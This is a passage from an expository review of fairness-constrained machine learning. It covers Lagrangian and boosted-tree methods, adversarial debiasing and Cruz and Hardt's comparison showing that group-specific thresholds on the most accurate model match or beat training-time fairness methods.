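| No constraint | 9.4 (1.5) | 14.3 (5.6) | 31.1 (10.8) |
| Hinge for both players, small mixture | 9.5 (−0.3) | 14.4 (0.3) | 36.8 (2.8) |
| Swap regret, small mixture | 9.5 (0.2) | 14.3 (5.6) | 31.7 (1.1) |
| Swap regret, best single model | 9.3 (−0.4) | 14.4 (1.5) | 31.3 (3.6) |
| Simpler version, small mixture | 9.5 (−0.2) | 14.3 (0.6) | 31.5 (1.5) |
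| Simpler version, best single model | 9.5 (−0.6) | 14.3 (−0.2) | 31.0 (−0.9) |

The simpler version's best single model met every limit on the test data with almost no loss of accuracy, even though it has no guarantee. Cotter and colleagues concluded that the extra complexity of swap regret had not proved worthwhile, although swap regret did clearly better on one of Google's own datasets. They recommend either the swap-regret mixture or the simpler version's best single model. They advise against keeping the last model, because training may stop at a bad point in the oscillation. On COMPAS, the last model from the hinge-only method had a higher error than the unconstrained network (32.3%) and nearly as large a violation (10.0 points).

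Small differences in the table mean little. The swap-regret mixture on Adult had the same test violation as training without a constraint, and Cotter and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of Black people with high incomes, 345 in the training data and 179 in the test data. A true positive rate estimated from 179 people has a standard error of up to 3.7 points, which is larger than most of the violations shown. Across all seven datasets, they judged the evidence inconclusive on whether giving the auditor the true rates improves results on new data.

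None of these tests imposed full equalized odds, and none included group-specific thresholds. The models had group membership as an input, so a lender in the same position could have used thresholds instead. The experiments do help in choosing between training-time methods. On COMPAS, smoothing the constraints for both players added about five points of error compared with the other versions.

How the lender words a constraint also matters. If no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate. At an overall rate of 0.2, a group may be 0.05 above it, and at 0.4 it may be 0.1 above. Cotter and colleagues found that a fixed margin above the overall rate usually gives more reasonable solutions. They advise setting the margin tighter than the lender needs, because violations tend to grow on new data.

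### Separate data for the auditor

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) dealt with this growth more directly in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. A flexible network can leave the auditor no violations to correct on the training data, so they split the data. The learner trains on one half, and the auditor measures the true rates on the other.

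The auditor's weights then act like hyperparameters tuned on validation data. The second half affects the learner only through m + 1 numbers, so there is much less opportunity to overfit the constraints. Cotter and colleagues proved, for versions of the algorithm they could analyse, that the difference between validation and true violations depends on the number of constraints and the amount of validation data, but not on the model's complexity. Woodworth and colleagues had obtained a similar guarantee by correcting the finished classifier on fresh data, but their correction works only for equalized odds. The two-dataset method extends the idea to other rate constraints.

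The experiments compared this split with giving both players all the training data. The figures below are test errors in per cent, averaged over 100 random splits. The brackets show the largest violation, in points.

| Dataset and constraint | Same data for both players | Separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, false positive rates | 17.3 (2.2) | 19.9 (−0.8) |
| Adult, share of positive predictions | 15.6 (1.1) | 16.9 (0.5) |
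| COMPAS, true positive rates | 35.3 (3.8) | 37.8 (0.4) |
| Google business listings, mainly true positive rates | 22.2 (7.3) | 22.1 (7.2) |

Splitting the data reduced the violations on three of the four datasets but raised the error on the same three. The problem is clearest on COMPAS, where Cotter and colleagues deliberately used a network that was too complex for the data. Without any constraint, the network exceeded the limit by 0.4 points in training and 4.6 points in testing. Splitting the data almost eliminated the test violation but raised the error by 2.5 points.

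Part of that increase probably comes from training the network on half as many people. The study did not test the obvious alternative of giving both players all the data and setting a stricter limit. A lender with few applicants in some group might lose less accuracy that way.

### FairGBM: constraints in boosted trees

Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees instead of neural networks because the trees tend to do well on tabular data such as loan applications. Boosting builds a score by adding small decision trees one at a time. Each new tree predicts the direction in which every training example's score should move to reduce the loss. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) adds fairness constraints by changing those directions.

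Their stand-ins use the logarithm instead of the hinge. For an applicant with score f, the stand-in is log(1 + e^(−f)) for refusing a repayer and log(1 + e^f) for approving a defaulter. For each group, a constraint limits how far the highest error rate in any group may exceed that group's own. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Combine the gradient of the ordinary loss with the gradients of the stand-ins, using the current multipliers.
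2. Fit a small tree to the result and add it to the model.
3. Measure the true error rates in each group.
4. Raise the multiplier of each constraint that the true rates violate, and lower the others, though never below zero.

These stand-ins are the same functions as the standard loss for boosted classifiers, so FairGBM, like reductions, amounts to reweighting and can level down in the same way. But FairGBM changes the weights after every tree, while reductions trains a whole new model before each change.

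Cruz and colleagues rely on the proxy-Lagrangian guarantee, which requires a smooth constraint that is never smaller than the true violation. FairGBM's constraint can fail this requirement because it subtracts one group's stand-in from another's, and the difference can be zero when the true rates are unequal, as it was for the ten repayers scored by hinge. The multipliers follow the true rates, so the method can still correct such a gap during training.

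Boosting also reduces the storage the mixture needs, because the model after 50 trees is the first 50 trees of the final model. The lender can draw a random number of trees for each applicant and add up only that many, starting from the first. Using all the trees for everyone gives a deterministic classifier, which often performs about as well but has no guarantee.

Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on the five American Community Survey tasks, equalizing false negative rates between men and women, which is equal opportunity. They trained 100 models with each method and chose among them by a weighted average of accuracy (75%) and fairness (25%). On their fairness scale, 100% means equal rates. The results for the income task were:

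| Method | Fairness | Accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained boosting | 74.6% | 81.1% | 4.6 hours |
| FairGBM | 99.3% | 81.7% | 9.9 hours |
| Exponentiated gradient | 93.8% | 81.6% | 99.4 hours |
| Grid search | 65.8% | 81.8% | 43.8 hours |

FairGBM took about twice as long as ordinary boosting and a tenth as long as exponentiated gradient. It had the best trade-off on the employment task and tied with exponentiated gradient on the other three. But the comparison puts the reductions methods at somewhat of a disadvantage. To keep the number of trained models equal, Cruz and colleagues tried ten configurations of exponentiated gradient, with ten rounds each, and a hundred configurations of FairGBM. Ten rounds may be too few for exponentiated gradient's multipliers to converge.

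Their other test used more than 500,000 applications to open a bank account online, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank could block at most 5% of legitimate customers, and the fairness constraint required it to block them at equal rates across age groups. FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud with a fairness of 87.5%, while unconstrained boosting caught 61.1% with a fairness of 66.6%. Grid search reached a fairness of 98.4% but caught only 23.7% of the fraud. The test could not include exponentiated gradient because it produces only yes-or-no decisions, so the bank cannot adjust a threshold to stay within the 5% limit.

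In both tests, Cruz and colleagues had FairGBM equalize one error rate at a time and compared it only with training-time methods and unconstrained boosting. They left out group-specific thresholds, arguing that these require knowing group membership at decision time and can be far from optimal. A bank could still apply such thresholds to the unconstrained models' scores, and Cruz and Hardt later compared FairGBM with that approach.

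## Adversarial debiasing: Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell

Lagrangian methods give each fairness constraint its own multiplier, whereas adversarial debiasing replaces the constraints with a second neural network. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train the lender's model, called the predictor, alongside an adversary that predicts each applicant's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary does better than chance, the output contains information about group membership, and training adjusts the predictor to remove it.

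### What the adversary sees

The adversary's inputs determine which criterion the method enforces. In the altered lending example, 70% of A and 50% of B would repay. With a perfect predictor, the lender approves 1,200 people, 58% of them in A, and refuses 800, 38% of them in A. An adversary that receives only the output can therefore predict the group better than chance, and training would push the predictor away from its perfect decisions. The adversary loses this advantage only when the lender approves the same share of each group, which is demographic parity.

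Now suppose the adversary also receives the true outcome. It can learn from the outcome alone that 58% of repayers and 38% of defaulters are in A, and the perfect predictor's decisions add nothing to that. Training now penalizes only the information about group membership that the output adds to the outcome, which is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. For equal opportunity, the lender can train the adversary on repayers alone. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) had already explored this technique in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*.

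The adversary takes the predictor's score as input because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient. The lender needs group labels only for training, so the finished model can be group-blind.

### An update with three terms

At each step, the adversary's weights move in the direction that lowers its own loss, L_A. The predictor's weights move in the opposite direction to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α × ∇L_A

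where L_P is the predictor's loss and both gradients are taken over the predictor's weights. The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The third makes the adversary less accurate, with a strength set by α. The middle term removes the part of the first that lies along the adversary's gradient.

To see why the projection matters, suppose the predictor has only two weights, so each possible model is a point on a map. Moving north lowers the adversary's loss, and moving south raises it. The first term, which reduces the predictor's own loss fastest, moves it three steps east and two north. Suppose the third term moves it one step south. Without the projection, the predictor moves three steps east and one north, which still lowers the adversary's loss. The projection cancels the two steps north, so the predictor moves three steps east and one south, which lowers its own loss and raises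 the adversary's.

The two remaining parts are at right angles, so they can't cancel each other, and the predictor keeps moving as long as the adversary's loss has any slope. In a simpler version that minimizes L_P − α × L_A, the gradients of the two terms can cancel while the error rates are still unequal. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), which weights the adversary's loss this way, reports that a model with too low an α just minimizes its prediction error and stays biased.

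### What it takes to guarantee equal error rates

Zhang and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(G | Y) is the average uncertainty about an applicant's group once the outcome is known, and it is the lowest loss an adversary can achieve from the outcome alone. If the adversary also sees the predictor's output, the lowest loss is H(G | Ŷ, Y). This is at most H(G | Y), because extra information never increases average uncertainty. The two are equal only if the output and the group are independent given the outcome, which is equalized odds. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information, which *FR-Train* (2020) uses to extend another adversarial method to equalized odds.

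This difference can be small even when error rates are far apart. In the original lending example, the equalized-odds gap is 0.2 and H(G | Y) is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An adversary that also used the lender's decisions could reduce its loss by only about 2%, to 0.678.

The guarantee needs several conditions:

- The adversary must be as good as any adversary could be with the same inputs. If it can only learn linear relationships, the guarantee rules out only linear relationships between output and group.
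- Both networks must converge.
- The adversary's loss must be convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most neural networks don't satisfy this.

The guarantee also does not cover accuracy. A predictor that gives everyone the same score gives an adversary no information about the protected attribute, and the proof uses such a predictor as its reference point.

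### The Adult experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with sex as the group. The predictor was a logistic regression that had sex among its inputs. For a predictor's score ŷ and a true label y, the adversary computed

s = σ((1 + |c|) × σ⁻¹(ŷ))

ĝ = w · [s, s × y, s × (1 − y)] + b

where σ is the logistic function and the adversary learns c, w and b. The first line sharpens the score. With c = 0 it leaves a score of 0.6 unchanged, but with c = 9 it turns 0.6 into 0.98 and 0.4 into 0.02. This lets the adversary respond to the yes-or-no decision at a threshold of 0.5 as well as to the score. As printed, the second line has no term for the label alone, so when s is close to zero the adversary makes nearly the same guess for high and low earners. It therefore can't represent every function of decision and label, as the guarantee would require.

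The first attempts got stuck in local minima, and the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues got better results by raising α in proportion to the square root of the step number and shrinking the predictor's step size in inverse proportion to the step number. By step 10,000, α is 100 times its initial value, but the product of α and the step size is a hundredth of its initial value, so the updates still shrink toward zero.

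They then trained the model once with the adversary and once without, and measured error rates on 16,281 people. The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate.

| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| False negative rate | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.435 |

The equalized-odds gap fell from 0.082 to 0.011, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Neither the remaining difference in false positive rates nor the one in false negative rates is statistically significant. But the test set contains only 590 high-earning women, so the difference in false negative rates has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and the true gap could be several points.

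The underlying counts show levelling down. The debiased model correctly identified two more high-earning women, but it wrongly classified 193 more low-earning women as high earners. It also missed 222 more high-earning men. Overall, it made 249 more mistakes, and women accounted for 191 of the increase. Group-specific thresholds would probably have needed a lottery to raise women's false positive rate this much without raising their true positive rate. Adversarial training did it with deterministic decisions, in effect by making the score worse for women.

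Zhang and colleagues compared these results with those of Beutel and colleagues, whose adversary reads a hidden layer of the network. Zhang and colleagues report that the earlier method left a gap of 0.147 in false positive rates and 0.070 in false negative rates, though its false negative rates were much lower than their own, at 0.08 for women and 0.15 for men. The comparison is loose. It gives the earlier method's unconstrained model gaps of 0.068 among low earners and 0.118 among high earners, while Beutel and colleagues report nearly the reverse, 0.108 and 0.059.

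Beutel and colleagues focused on how much group data the adversary needs. Training it on just 500 people, 1.5% of the training data, significantly affected most fairness measures, which is encouraging for a lender that knows the group of only a few applicants. Training it on equal numbers of men and women made the results more stable and the gaps smaller, but also reduced accuracy more.

### Recidivism prediction

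Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (*Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, 2018) applied a simplified version of the method to the COMPAS data, with Black and white defendants as the groups. They dropped the projection term and subtracted the adversary's loss from the predictor's, with α = 1. The gap in false positive rates fell from 0.15 to 0.01 and the gap in false negative rates from 0.27 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 0.70. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the score ranks people, fell from 0.72 to 0.70.

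The adversary in the reported model was not given the true outcome, so the training target was demographic parity. Training for parity can also produce roughly equal error rates when the groups' base rates are similar. Suppose two groups' rearrest rates differ by 10 points, and both groups have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. Equalized odds then holds, and the shares marked as high risk differ by only 4 points. If base rates differed more, the lender or court would have to choose between the two criteria.

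Wadsworth and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.65 for the thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, but they took that figure from earlier work and did not try thresholds on their own network. Their result shows that an adversary can nearly close the gap on this dataset, but not that it loses less accuracy than thresholds would.

### Training that does not settle

Zhang and colleagues call their method "hard to get right and often touchy", and warn that poor settings make it diverge quickly. Fairlearn, an open-source library that includes the method, gives similar warnings in its guide to adversarial mitigation. The predictor may end up giving nearly everyone the same prediction, or the adversary may become so accurate that the predictor gets no useful gradient.

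Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* example shows this on the Adult dataset, with demographic parity as the target. At three successive checks during training, the model gave a positive prediction to 60%, 5% and 9% of people, with accuracies of 61%, 80% and 81%. The gap in positive prediction rates between men and women was below half a percentage point each time, so someone who tracked only the gap would have missed these swings.

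Equalized odds seems to be harder to reach with adversarial debiasing than demographic parity. In its own implementation, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) reduced the demographic parity gap on the Adult dataset from 0.193 to 0.025. When it targeted equalized odds, the gap fell only from 0.128 to 0.094, whereas the reductions method brought it down to 0.017. On synthetic recruiting data, adversarial training increased the equalized-odds gap from 0.088 to 0.119. CDEI suggests that the predictor performs poorly because it has no access to the true labels, which are needed to determine what information about group membership it may keep. CDEI also cites instability, and acknowledges that it switched the penalty on suddenly instead of increasing it gradually.

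Results also vary between runs. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran adversarial debiasing on Adult and found an average gap in true positive rates of 14.2 points, with a spread of 8.6 points. They were promoting a rival method, and their adversary may have targeted demographic parity rather than equalized odds. But the gap in the share of positive predictions, which demographic parity aims to close, varied about as much, averaging 16.3 points with a spread of 7.5.

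A lender can't tell from the adversary's accuracy alone whether debiasing worked, because an adversary at chance level may have failed to learn. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, about the same as guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the encoder was finished, still identified the protected attribute 56% of the time.

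*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that predict whether students will answer their next question correctly, describes a useful check. With a penalty weight of 1, the adversary's loss was within 0.005 nats of chance. The study then lowered the weight to 0.1, which put less pressure on the predictor to hide group membership, to see whether the adversary could detect it. It could for some architectures but not all. Even when the adversary works, a loss this close to chance can leave a sizable difference between groups. If a lender approved 55% of one group and 45% of another group of the same size, the best adversary using only those decisions would beat chance by just 0.005 nats.

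### Similar scores, different decisions

If the score were exactly independent of group among repayers and among defaulters, every threshold would give the groups equal error rates. *FairITR* (2026) includes a short general proof that when a network's internal representation is independent of group, so is any deterministic decision based on it. This property is part of the appeal of *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, which proposes adversarial training for organizations that share representations with third parties whose objectives they don't know.

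Approximate independence gives much weaker protection. Suppose all of A's repayers score 0.51 and all of B's score 0.49. The average scores are almost the same, but at a threshold of 0.5 the lender approves every repayer in A and none in B. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap in decisions can come arbitrarily close to 1 in cases like this, and that no constant rescaling of the scores fixes the problem in general. An adversary that responds smoothly to the score could easily miss the difference between 0.49 and 0.51, so the sharpening step in Zhang and colleagues' adversary is useful.

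The drawback of sharpening is that it focuses the adversary on decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so the adversary may not detect unequal error rates at 0.8. If a lender later tightened its credit policy, the gap in error rates could return. Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, found that models trained to be fair at one threshold can become unfair at another, and proposed equalizing the groups' whole score distributions. *ABCFair* (2024) recommends comparing methods on both scores and decisions, since in high-stakes settings a human may see the score and make the final decision.

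### Resampled group labels

*Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) gives the adversary a different task. For each person in the training data, the method draws an artificial group label at random, based only on the true outcome. In the altered lending example, each repayer gets the label A with probability 0.58 and each defaulter with probability 0.38. Because the draw doesn't use the score, the artificial labels satisfy equalized odds by construction. The adversary receives a score, an outcome and a label, and predicts whether the label is real or artificial. If no adversary can do this better than chance, the real labels satisfy equalized odds too.

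To make training more stable, they add a second penalty that doesn't depend on the adversary. This penalty grows with the difference between the score's covariance with the real label and its covariance with the artificial label. It gives the predictor a steady signal about linear dependence even when the adversary performs badly.

The artificial labels also allow a statistical test of any finished model. The tester fits a second model that predicts the score from the outcome and the group label, then measures its error on new people, first with their real labels and then with many sets of artificial ones. If the error is lower with the real labels than with nearly all the artificial sets, the finished model violates equalized odds. A model with unequal error rates may still pass, since a small sample can fail to reveal the gap.

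Romano and colleagues compared their resampling method with adversarial debiasing on two regression tasks, medical usage and violent crime, and on a task that sorts nursery school applications into four classes. Over 20 random splits of each dataset, resampling was slightly more accurate on the regression tasks. On the nursery data, adversarial debiasing with a linear model appeared to violate equalized odds, while resampling did not. Both methods needed a lot of tuning. For adversarial debiasing, they searched penalty weights from 0.2 to 0.99 on the regression tasks and from 0.9 to 0.999999 on the nursery data. They describe the tuning as partly manual, and they did it once on each full dataset, including data later used for testing, so the results for every method are somewhat optimistic.

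They left out yes-or-no decisions because other methods for those already existed, so their study doesn't show whether resampling would serve a lender better than group-specific thresholds. Cruz and Hardt's much larger comparison doesn't settle this either, because it includes no adversarial methods.

Resampling is difficult when a lender wants to protect several attributes at once, such as race, sex and age. The lender has to estimate how common each combination is among repayers and among defaulters, and many combinations are rare. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, avoid this by estimating the outcome from the attributes, which a lender can do with an ordinary repayment model. They use that model to shuffle the existing attribute records among applicants, so every artificial record is a combination that occurs in the data. They prove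 that the ideal solution to their training problem is both fair and as accurate as possible, but only if such a predictor exists. When it doesn't, the penalty weight again determines how much accuracy the lender gives up.

The adversary can also be useful after training. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) builds on Zhang and colleagues' update to adjust an existing model's predictions, so a lender could use an adversary without retraining the model.

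## Eleven thousand models compared: Cruz and Hardt

The studies that introduced training-time methods seldom compared them fairly with group-specific thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues applied thresholds only at exact equality, and the FairGBM study omitted them. Cruz and Hardt attempted a fair comparison in a paper for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They trained 11,000 models and concluded that adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model gives trade-offs at least as good as those of any other method they could test.

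### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Earlier studies often compared methods that left gaps of different sizes between groups. Training-time methods rarely reach exact equality, but researchers usually apply post-processing to reach it, because Hardt and colleagues' ternary search is simple and covers that case. Popular fairness libraries had no efficient way to choose thresholds for a relaxed constraint.

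In the running example, exact equality gives the lender an overall error of 0.35. If the lender allows a gap of 0.05, it can leave B at (0.3, 0.6) and move A to (0.25, 0.65), which lowers the error to 0.325. A training-time method with a gap of 0.05 could therefore beat exact thresholds by 2.5 percentage points without using the applicants' files any better.

The difference can be even larger. In an example from their conference slides, Cruz and Hardt start with thresholds that give 80.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.44. Reducing the gap to 0.05 lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, to 79.9%. Closing it completely lowers accuracy by another 2.3 points, to 77.6%, which is more than ten times the first drop.

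The other error was to compare methods that start from different base models. If a researcher builds a fairness method on boosted trees and compares it with thresholds on a logistic regression, the fairness method may perform better only because the trees predict repayment better. Using the same learning algorithm for both doesn't fully solve this, because the researcher may have tuned one method more carefully, or the fairness method may average many trained models, which can improve predictions even without a fairness constraint.

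### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt take the score of a constrained model and choose a new threshold for each group to maximize accuracy alone. This lets them separate the quality of the score from the way the method equalizes error rates. They call the procedure unprocessing because it is roughly the inverse of post-processing. They write π_r(f) for the most accurate classifier that can be made from a model f with group-specific thresholds while keeping the gap in error rates between groups to at most r. Unprocessing is π_∞(f), which puts no limit on the gap.

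Their illustration has two models, A and B (unrelated to the lender's groups). Suppose model A has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.25 after ordinary training. Exact post-processing closes the gap and lowers its accuracy to 76%. Model B comes from a fairness method and has an accuracy of 78% and a gap of 0.05. Model B is more accurate than the post-processed model A but less fair, so neither is clearly better.

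Unprocessing model B gives a third model, B*, which uses the same score without the constraint. If B* has an accuracy of 82%, model B has the better score, and its advantage may not come from how it enforced fairness. A researcher can check this by post-processing B* to a gap of 0.05. If its accuracy is then at least 78%, thresholds on the same score do at least as well as the fairness method. If B* has an accuracy of only 79% before post-processing, model A has the better score, and Cruz and Hardt would expect model A to match or beat model B once its thresholds also allow a gap of 0.05.

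This expectation is a hypothesis about real data and can be wrong. In Woodworth and colleagues' clean-record example, one score might use only group membership and another only the payment record. Unprocessing gives both an error of 0.1, because in either case the most accurate thresholds approve everyone in A and refuse everyone in B. When no gap is allowed, the first score's error rises to 0.5 and the second's to 0.2.

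On the census income task, Cruz and Hardt checked several pairs of models, such as ordinary boosted trees and a random forest trained with exponentiated gradient. In each pair, the model with the higher unprocessed accuracy also gave better results after post-processing, at every equalized odds gap.

Unprocessing barely changed unconstrained models. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to calibration, which unconstrained training tends to produce within each group. When false positives and false negatives count equally, the most accurate threshold for a calibrated score is 0.5 in every group, and unconstrained models already use it.

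Models trained with exponentiated gradient and FairGBM changed much more. Before unprocessing, they had smaller gaps and lower accuracy than ordinary boosted trees, with little or no overlap. Afterwards, the two sets overlapped clearly, so their scores were largely interchangeable. This fits the earlier finding that reweighting a flexible model amounts to setting group-specific thresholds.

### A linear program for a permitted gap

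To compare methods at equal gaps, Cruz and Hardt needed the best thresholds for any allowed gap r. Their program chooses a false positive rate and a true positive rate for each group g, which must lie in the convex hull of that group's ROC curve. It minimizes

c₁ × Pr(Y = 0) × FPR + c₂ × Pr(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

where c₁ is the cost of a false positive and c₂ the cost of a false negative. The overall rates are averages of the group rates:

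FPR = sum over g of Pr(G = g | Y = 0) × FPR(g)

TPR = sum over g of Pr(G = g | Y = 1) × TPR(g)

For every pair of groups g and h, the rates must also satisfy

|FPR(g) − FPR(h)| ≤ r and |TPR(g) − TPR(h)| ≤ r

When r is zero, all groups share one point, so the solver has only two numbers to find. Each group can have its own point when r is positive, so four groups need eight numbers. The problem is still linear, because with finite data each hull is a polygon. Solving it usually takes a few seconds, and computing the scores takes up most of the post-processing time.

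Relaxing the constraint can also remove the need to randomize. Cruz and Hardt show a case in which a tolerance of 0.05 lets every group stay on the edge of its hull. The lender in the running example still has to randomize, because (0.25, 0.65) lies below A's curve.

They released the program as a free Python package. Its entry in the Python Package Index, *Achieve error-rate parity between protected groups for any predictor*, lists equal opportunity and demographic parity among other criteria it can enforce. The user can also limit the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates instead of the larger of the two.

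### Twenty methods and eleven scenarios

Cruz and Hardt combined four ordinary learning algorithms (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM work during training, while the other two methods change the data before training. Learned fair representations re-encode each person's features to hide group membership, and the correlation remover strips out the part of each feature that is linearly related to group membership.

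Both pre-processing methods work with all four algorithms, which gives eight pairings. Exponentiated gradient also works with all four, grid search with every algorithm except neural networks, and FairGBM only with boosted trees. With the four ordinary algorithms, that makes 20 methods. Cruz and Hardt trained each one 50 times with randomly chosen settings, so each scenario has 1,000 models. This gave every method many chances to do well, and it indirectly tested whether tuning alone can make an ordinary model fairer.

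Ten of the 11 scenarios come from the five American Community Survey tasks that Ding and colleagues created. Each task appears once with four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and some other race) and once with only White and Black people. Cruz and Hardt included the two-group versions, which have fewer constraints, to give the training-time methods their best chance. The last scenario uses the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), with 49,075 records and three racial and ethnic groups. The models predict who will have at least ten medical visits in a year.

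Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of its measurement problems. They also criticize the German credit dataset, which has only 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975 and from which researchers cannot accurately recover each person's sex.

For each census scenario, they followed the same steps:

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess every model on a validation set, another 20%.
3. Select the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and ignore its gap.
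4. On the validation set, find the best thresholds for this model at every tolerance from zero up to its own gap, in steps of 0.01.
5. On the remaining 20%, compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models.

Step 5 favours the competitors because it compares a single model's curve with the best of 1,000 test results, some of which will look good by luck. On the other hand, post-processing fits its thresholds to validation data that the competing methods never train on. This probably makes little difference on the census tasks, where the smallest validation set has about 120,000 people, but it could matter more on MEPS, whose validation set has about 10,000.

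### One model against a thousand

In all 11 scenarios, the curve from the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Cruz and Hardt therefore recommend: "Take the best available unconstrained model and optimize over group-specific thresholds."

Methods reported as "matched" could differ by more when the test set is smaller. The income task has about 320,000 test records, enough to measure an accuracy near 80% to within about 0.14 percentage points either way. MEPS has 15,675, so the margin at a similar accuracy would be about 0.6 points. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that MEPS had the most variable results of their datasets. A method that was half a point better on MEPS could easily have gone unnoticed.

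The starting gaps also varied widely. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four groups but only 0.16 with two. With two groups, the most accurate models on the other four tasks had gaps below 0.1, and on employment and change of address the gaps were below 0.01. Those last two scenarios barely test a fairness method because there is so little to correct, and Cruz and Hardt advise against using them as benchmarks. The four-group income task is a more demanding test than most of the others. The 11 scenarios are also not independent, since each two-group version reuses part of the four-group data.

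Among the fairness methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM gave the best trade-offs, and neither was consistently better. Both pre-processing methods did poorly. Learned fair representations could bring the gap close to zero, but accuracy dropped sharply. No model based on logistic regression came near the best combinations of accuracy and fairness.

Weak learners could have made the competing methods look worse than they were, so Cruz and Hardt repeated the comparison with only the 300 models based on boosted trees and found the same pattern. They also note that constrained models varied widely in how closely they satisfied the constraint, while thresholds gave finer control over the gap.

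### When the most accurate model comes from a fairness method

The most accurate model used boosted trees on all five census tasks with four groups, and on three of them a fairness method produced that model.

| Task | Records | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary boosted trees |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | Ordinary boosted trees |
| Length of commute | 1.4 million | Boosted trees with correlation remover |
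| Employment | 2.3 million | Boosted trees with correlation remover |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Boosted trees with grid search |

Cruz and Hardt infer that in such cases the fairness method made fairer decisions by finding a more accurate score. Otherwise, they argue, unprocessing would not have turned its model into the most accurate one. They suggest that some fairness methods benefit from using more computation than ordinary training, and they cite research in which fairness constraints helped models learn from noisy labels or handle changes in the population.

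Chance could explain much of this. Only 50 of the 300 boosted-tree models in each scenario were ordinary ones, so if all six kinds were equally accurate, an ordinary model would come first one time in six. Ordinary models came first in two of the five scenarios, which is not evidence that fairness methods generally improve the score.

Cruz and Hardt showed only that thresholds on the most accurate available score are hard to beat, and on three tasks that score came from fairness-aware training. A lender that tried only ordinary boosted trees would have started from a less accurate model on those tasks, at least in the sample used to choose the model. The difference was probably small, since the two kinds of model overlapped closely on the income task after unprocessing.

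Combining the two approaches does not seem to help much, judging by the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. They think training can change what the model represents internally, while post-processing adjusts only its outputs.

### Training time

On the income and health insurance tasks, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to fit as ordinary boosted trees. On the other datasets, exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long. Pre-processing lengthened training but kept it within the same order of magnitude. FairGBM added relatively little time, and post-processing added only a little to the time needed for the base model.

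The study used 20,526 hours of processor time, or about two weeks on a 64-core machine. The median training time was 10 minutes per model, but the mean was 112 minutes because a few methods were very slow. Cruz and Hardt set aside 64 gigabytes of memory for each exponentiated gradient or grid search run, compared with a minimum of 16 for the others.

The study gave each method 50 attempts regardless of how long they took, so exponentiated gradient received far more computing time than ordinary boosting. A lender with a fixed computing budget could train about ten ordinary models for every one from exponentiated gradient, then keep the most accurate. The study therefore understates the practical advantage of thresholds for such a lender.

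### Why the 2018 study ranked the methods differently

Agarwal and colleagues had reported that reductions matched or beat post-processing. This only partly conflicts with Cruz and Hardt. Both studies count a statistical tie as a match, so where the methods perform equally well, it is correct to say that either one matched or beat the other. The findings conflict over the cases in the 2018 study where post-processing had a higher error at a statistically similar disparity.

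The difference in tolerance could explain many of these cases. A gap too small to detect in the 2018 test sets could still have given the reduction an advantage over exact thresholds. In the slide example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 0.05 raised accuracy by 2.3 points.

The two studies also chose thresholds on different data. Agarwal and colleagues used the training examples, while Cruz and Hardt used data held out from training. A flexible model such as boosted trees separates repayers from defaulters better in its training data than in new data. ROC curves drawn from training data are therefore too optimistic, and thresholds chosen from them may not be the best ones for new applicants. Using the training data probably had only a modest effect on fairness in the 2018 study, since the disparities on the test data remained close to zero, but it could have reduced accuracy.

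Cruz and Hardt also made every competitor's score available for post-processing, which removed any advantage that a reduction gains from mixing several models. They would have set thresholds on exponentiated gradient's score if it had been the most accurate, but it never was on the five census tasks with four groups.

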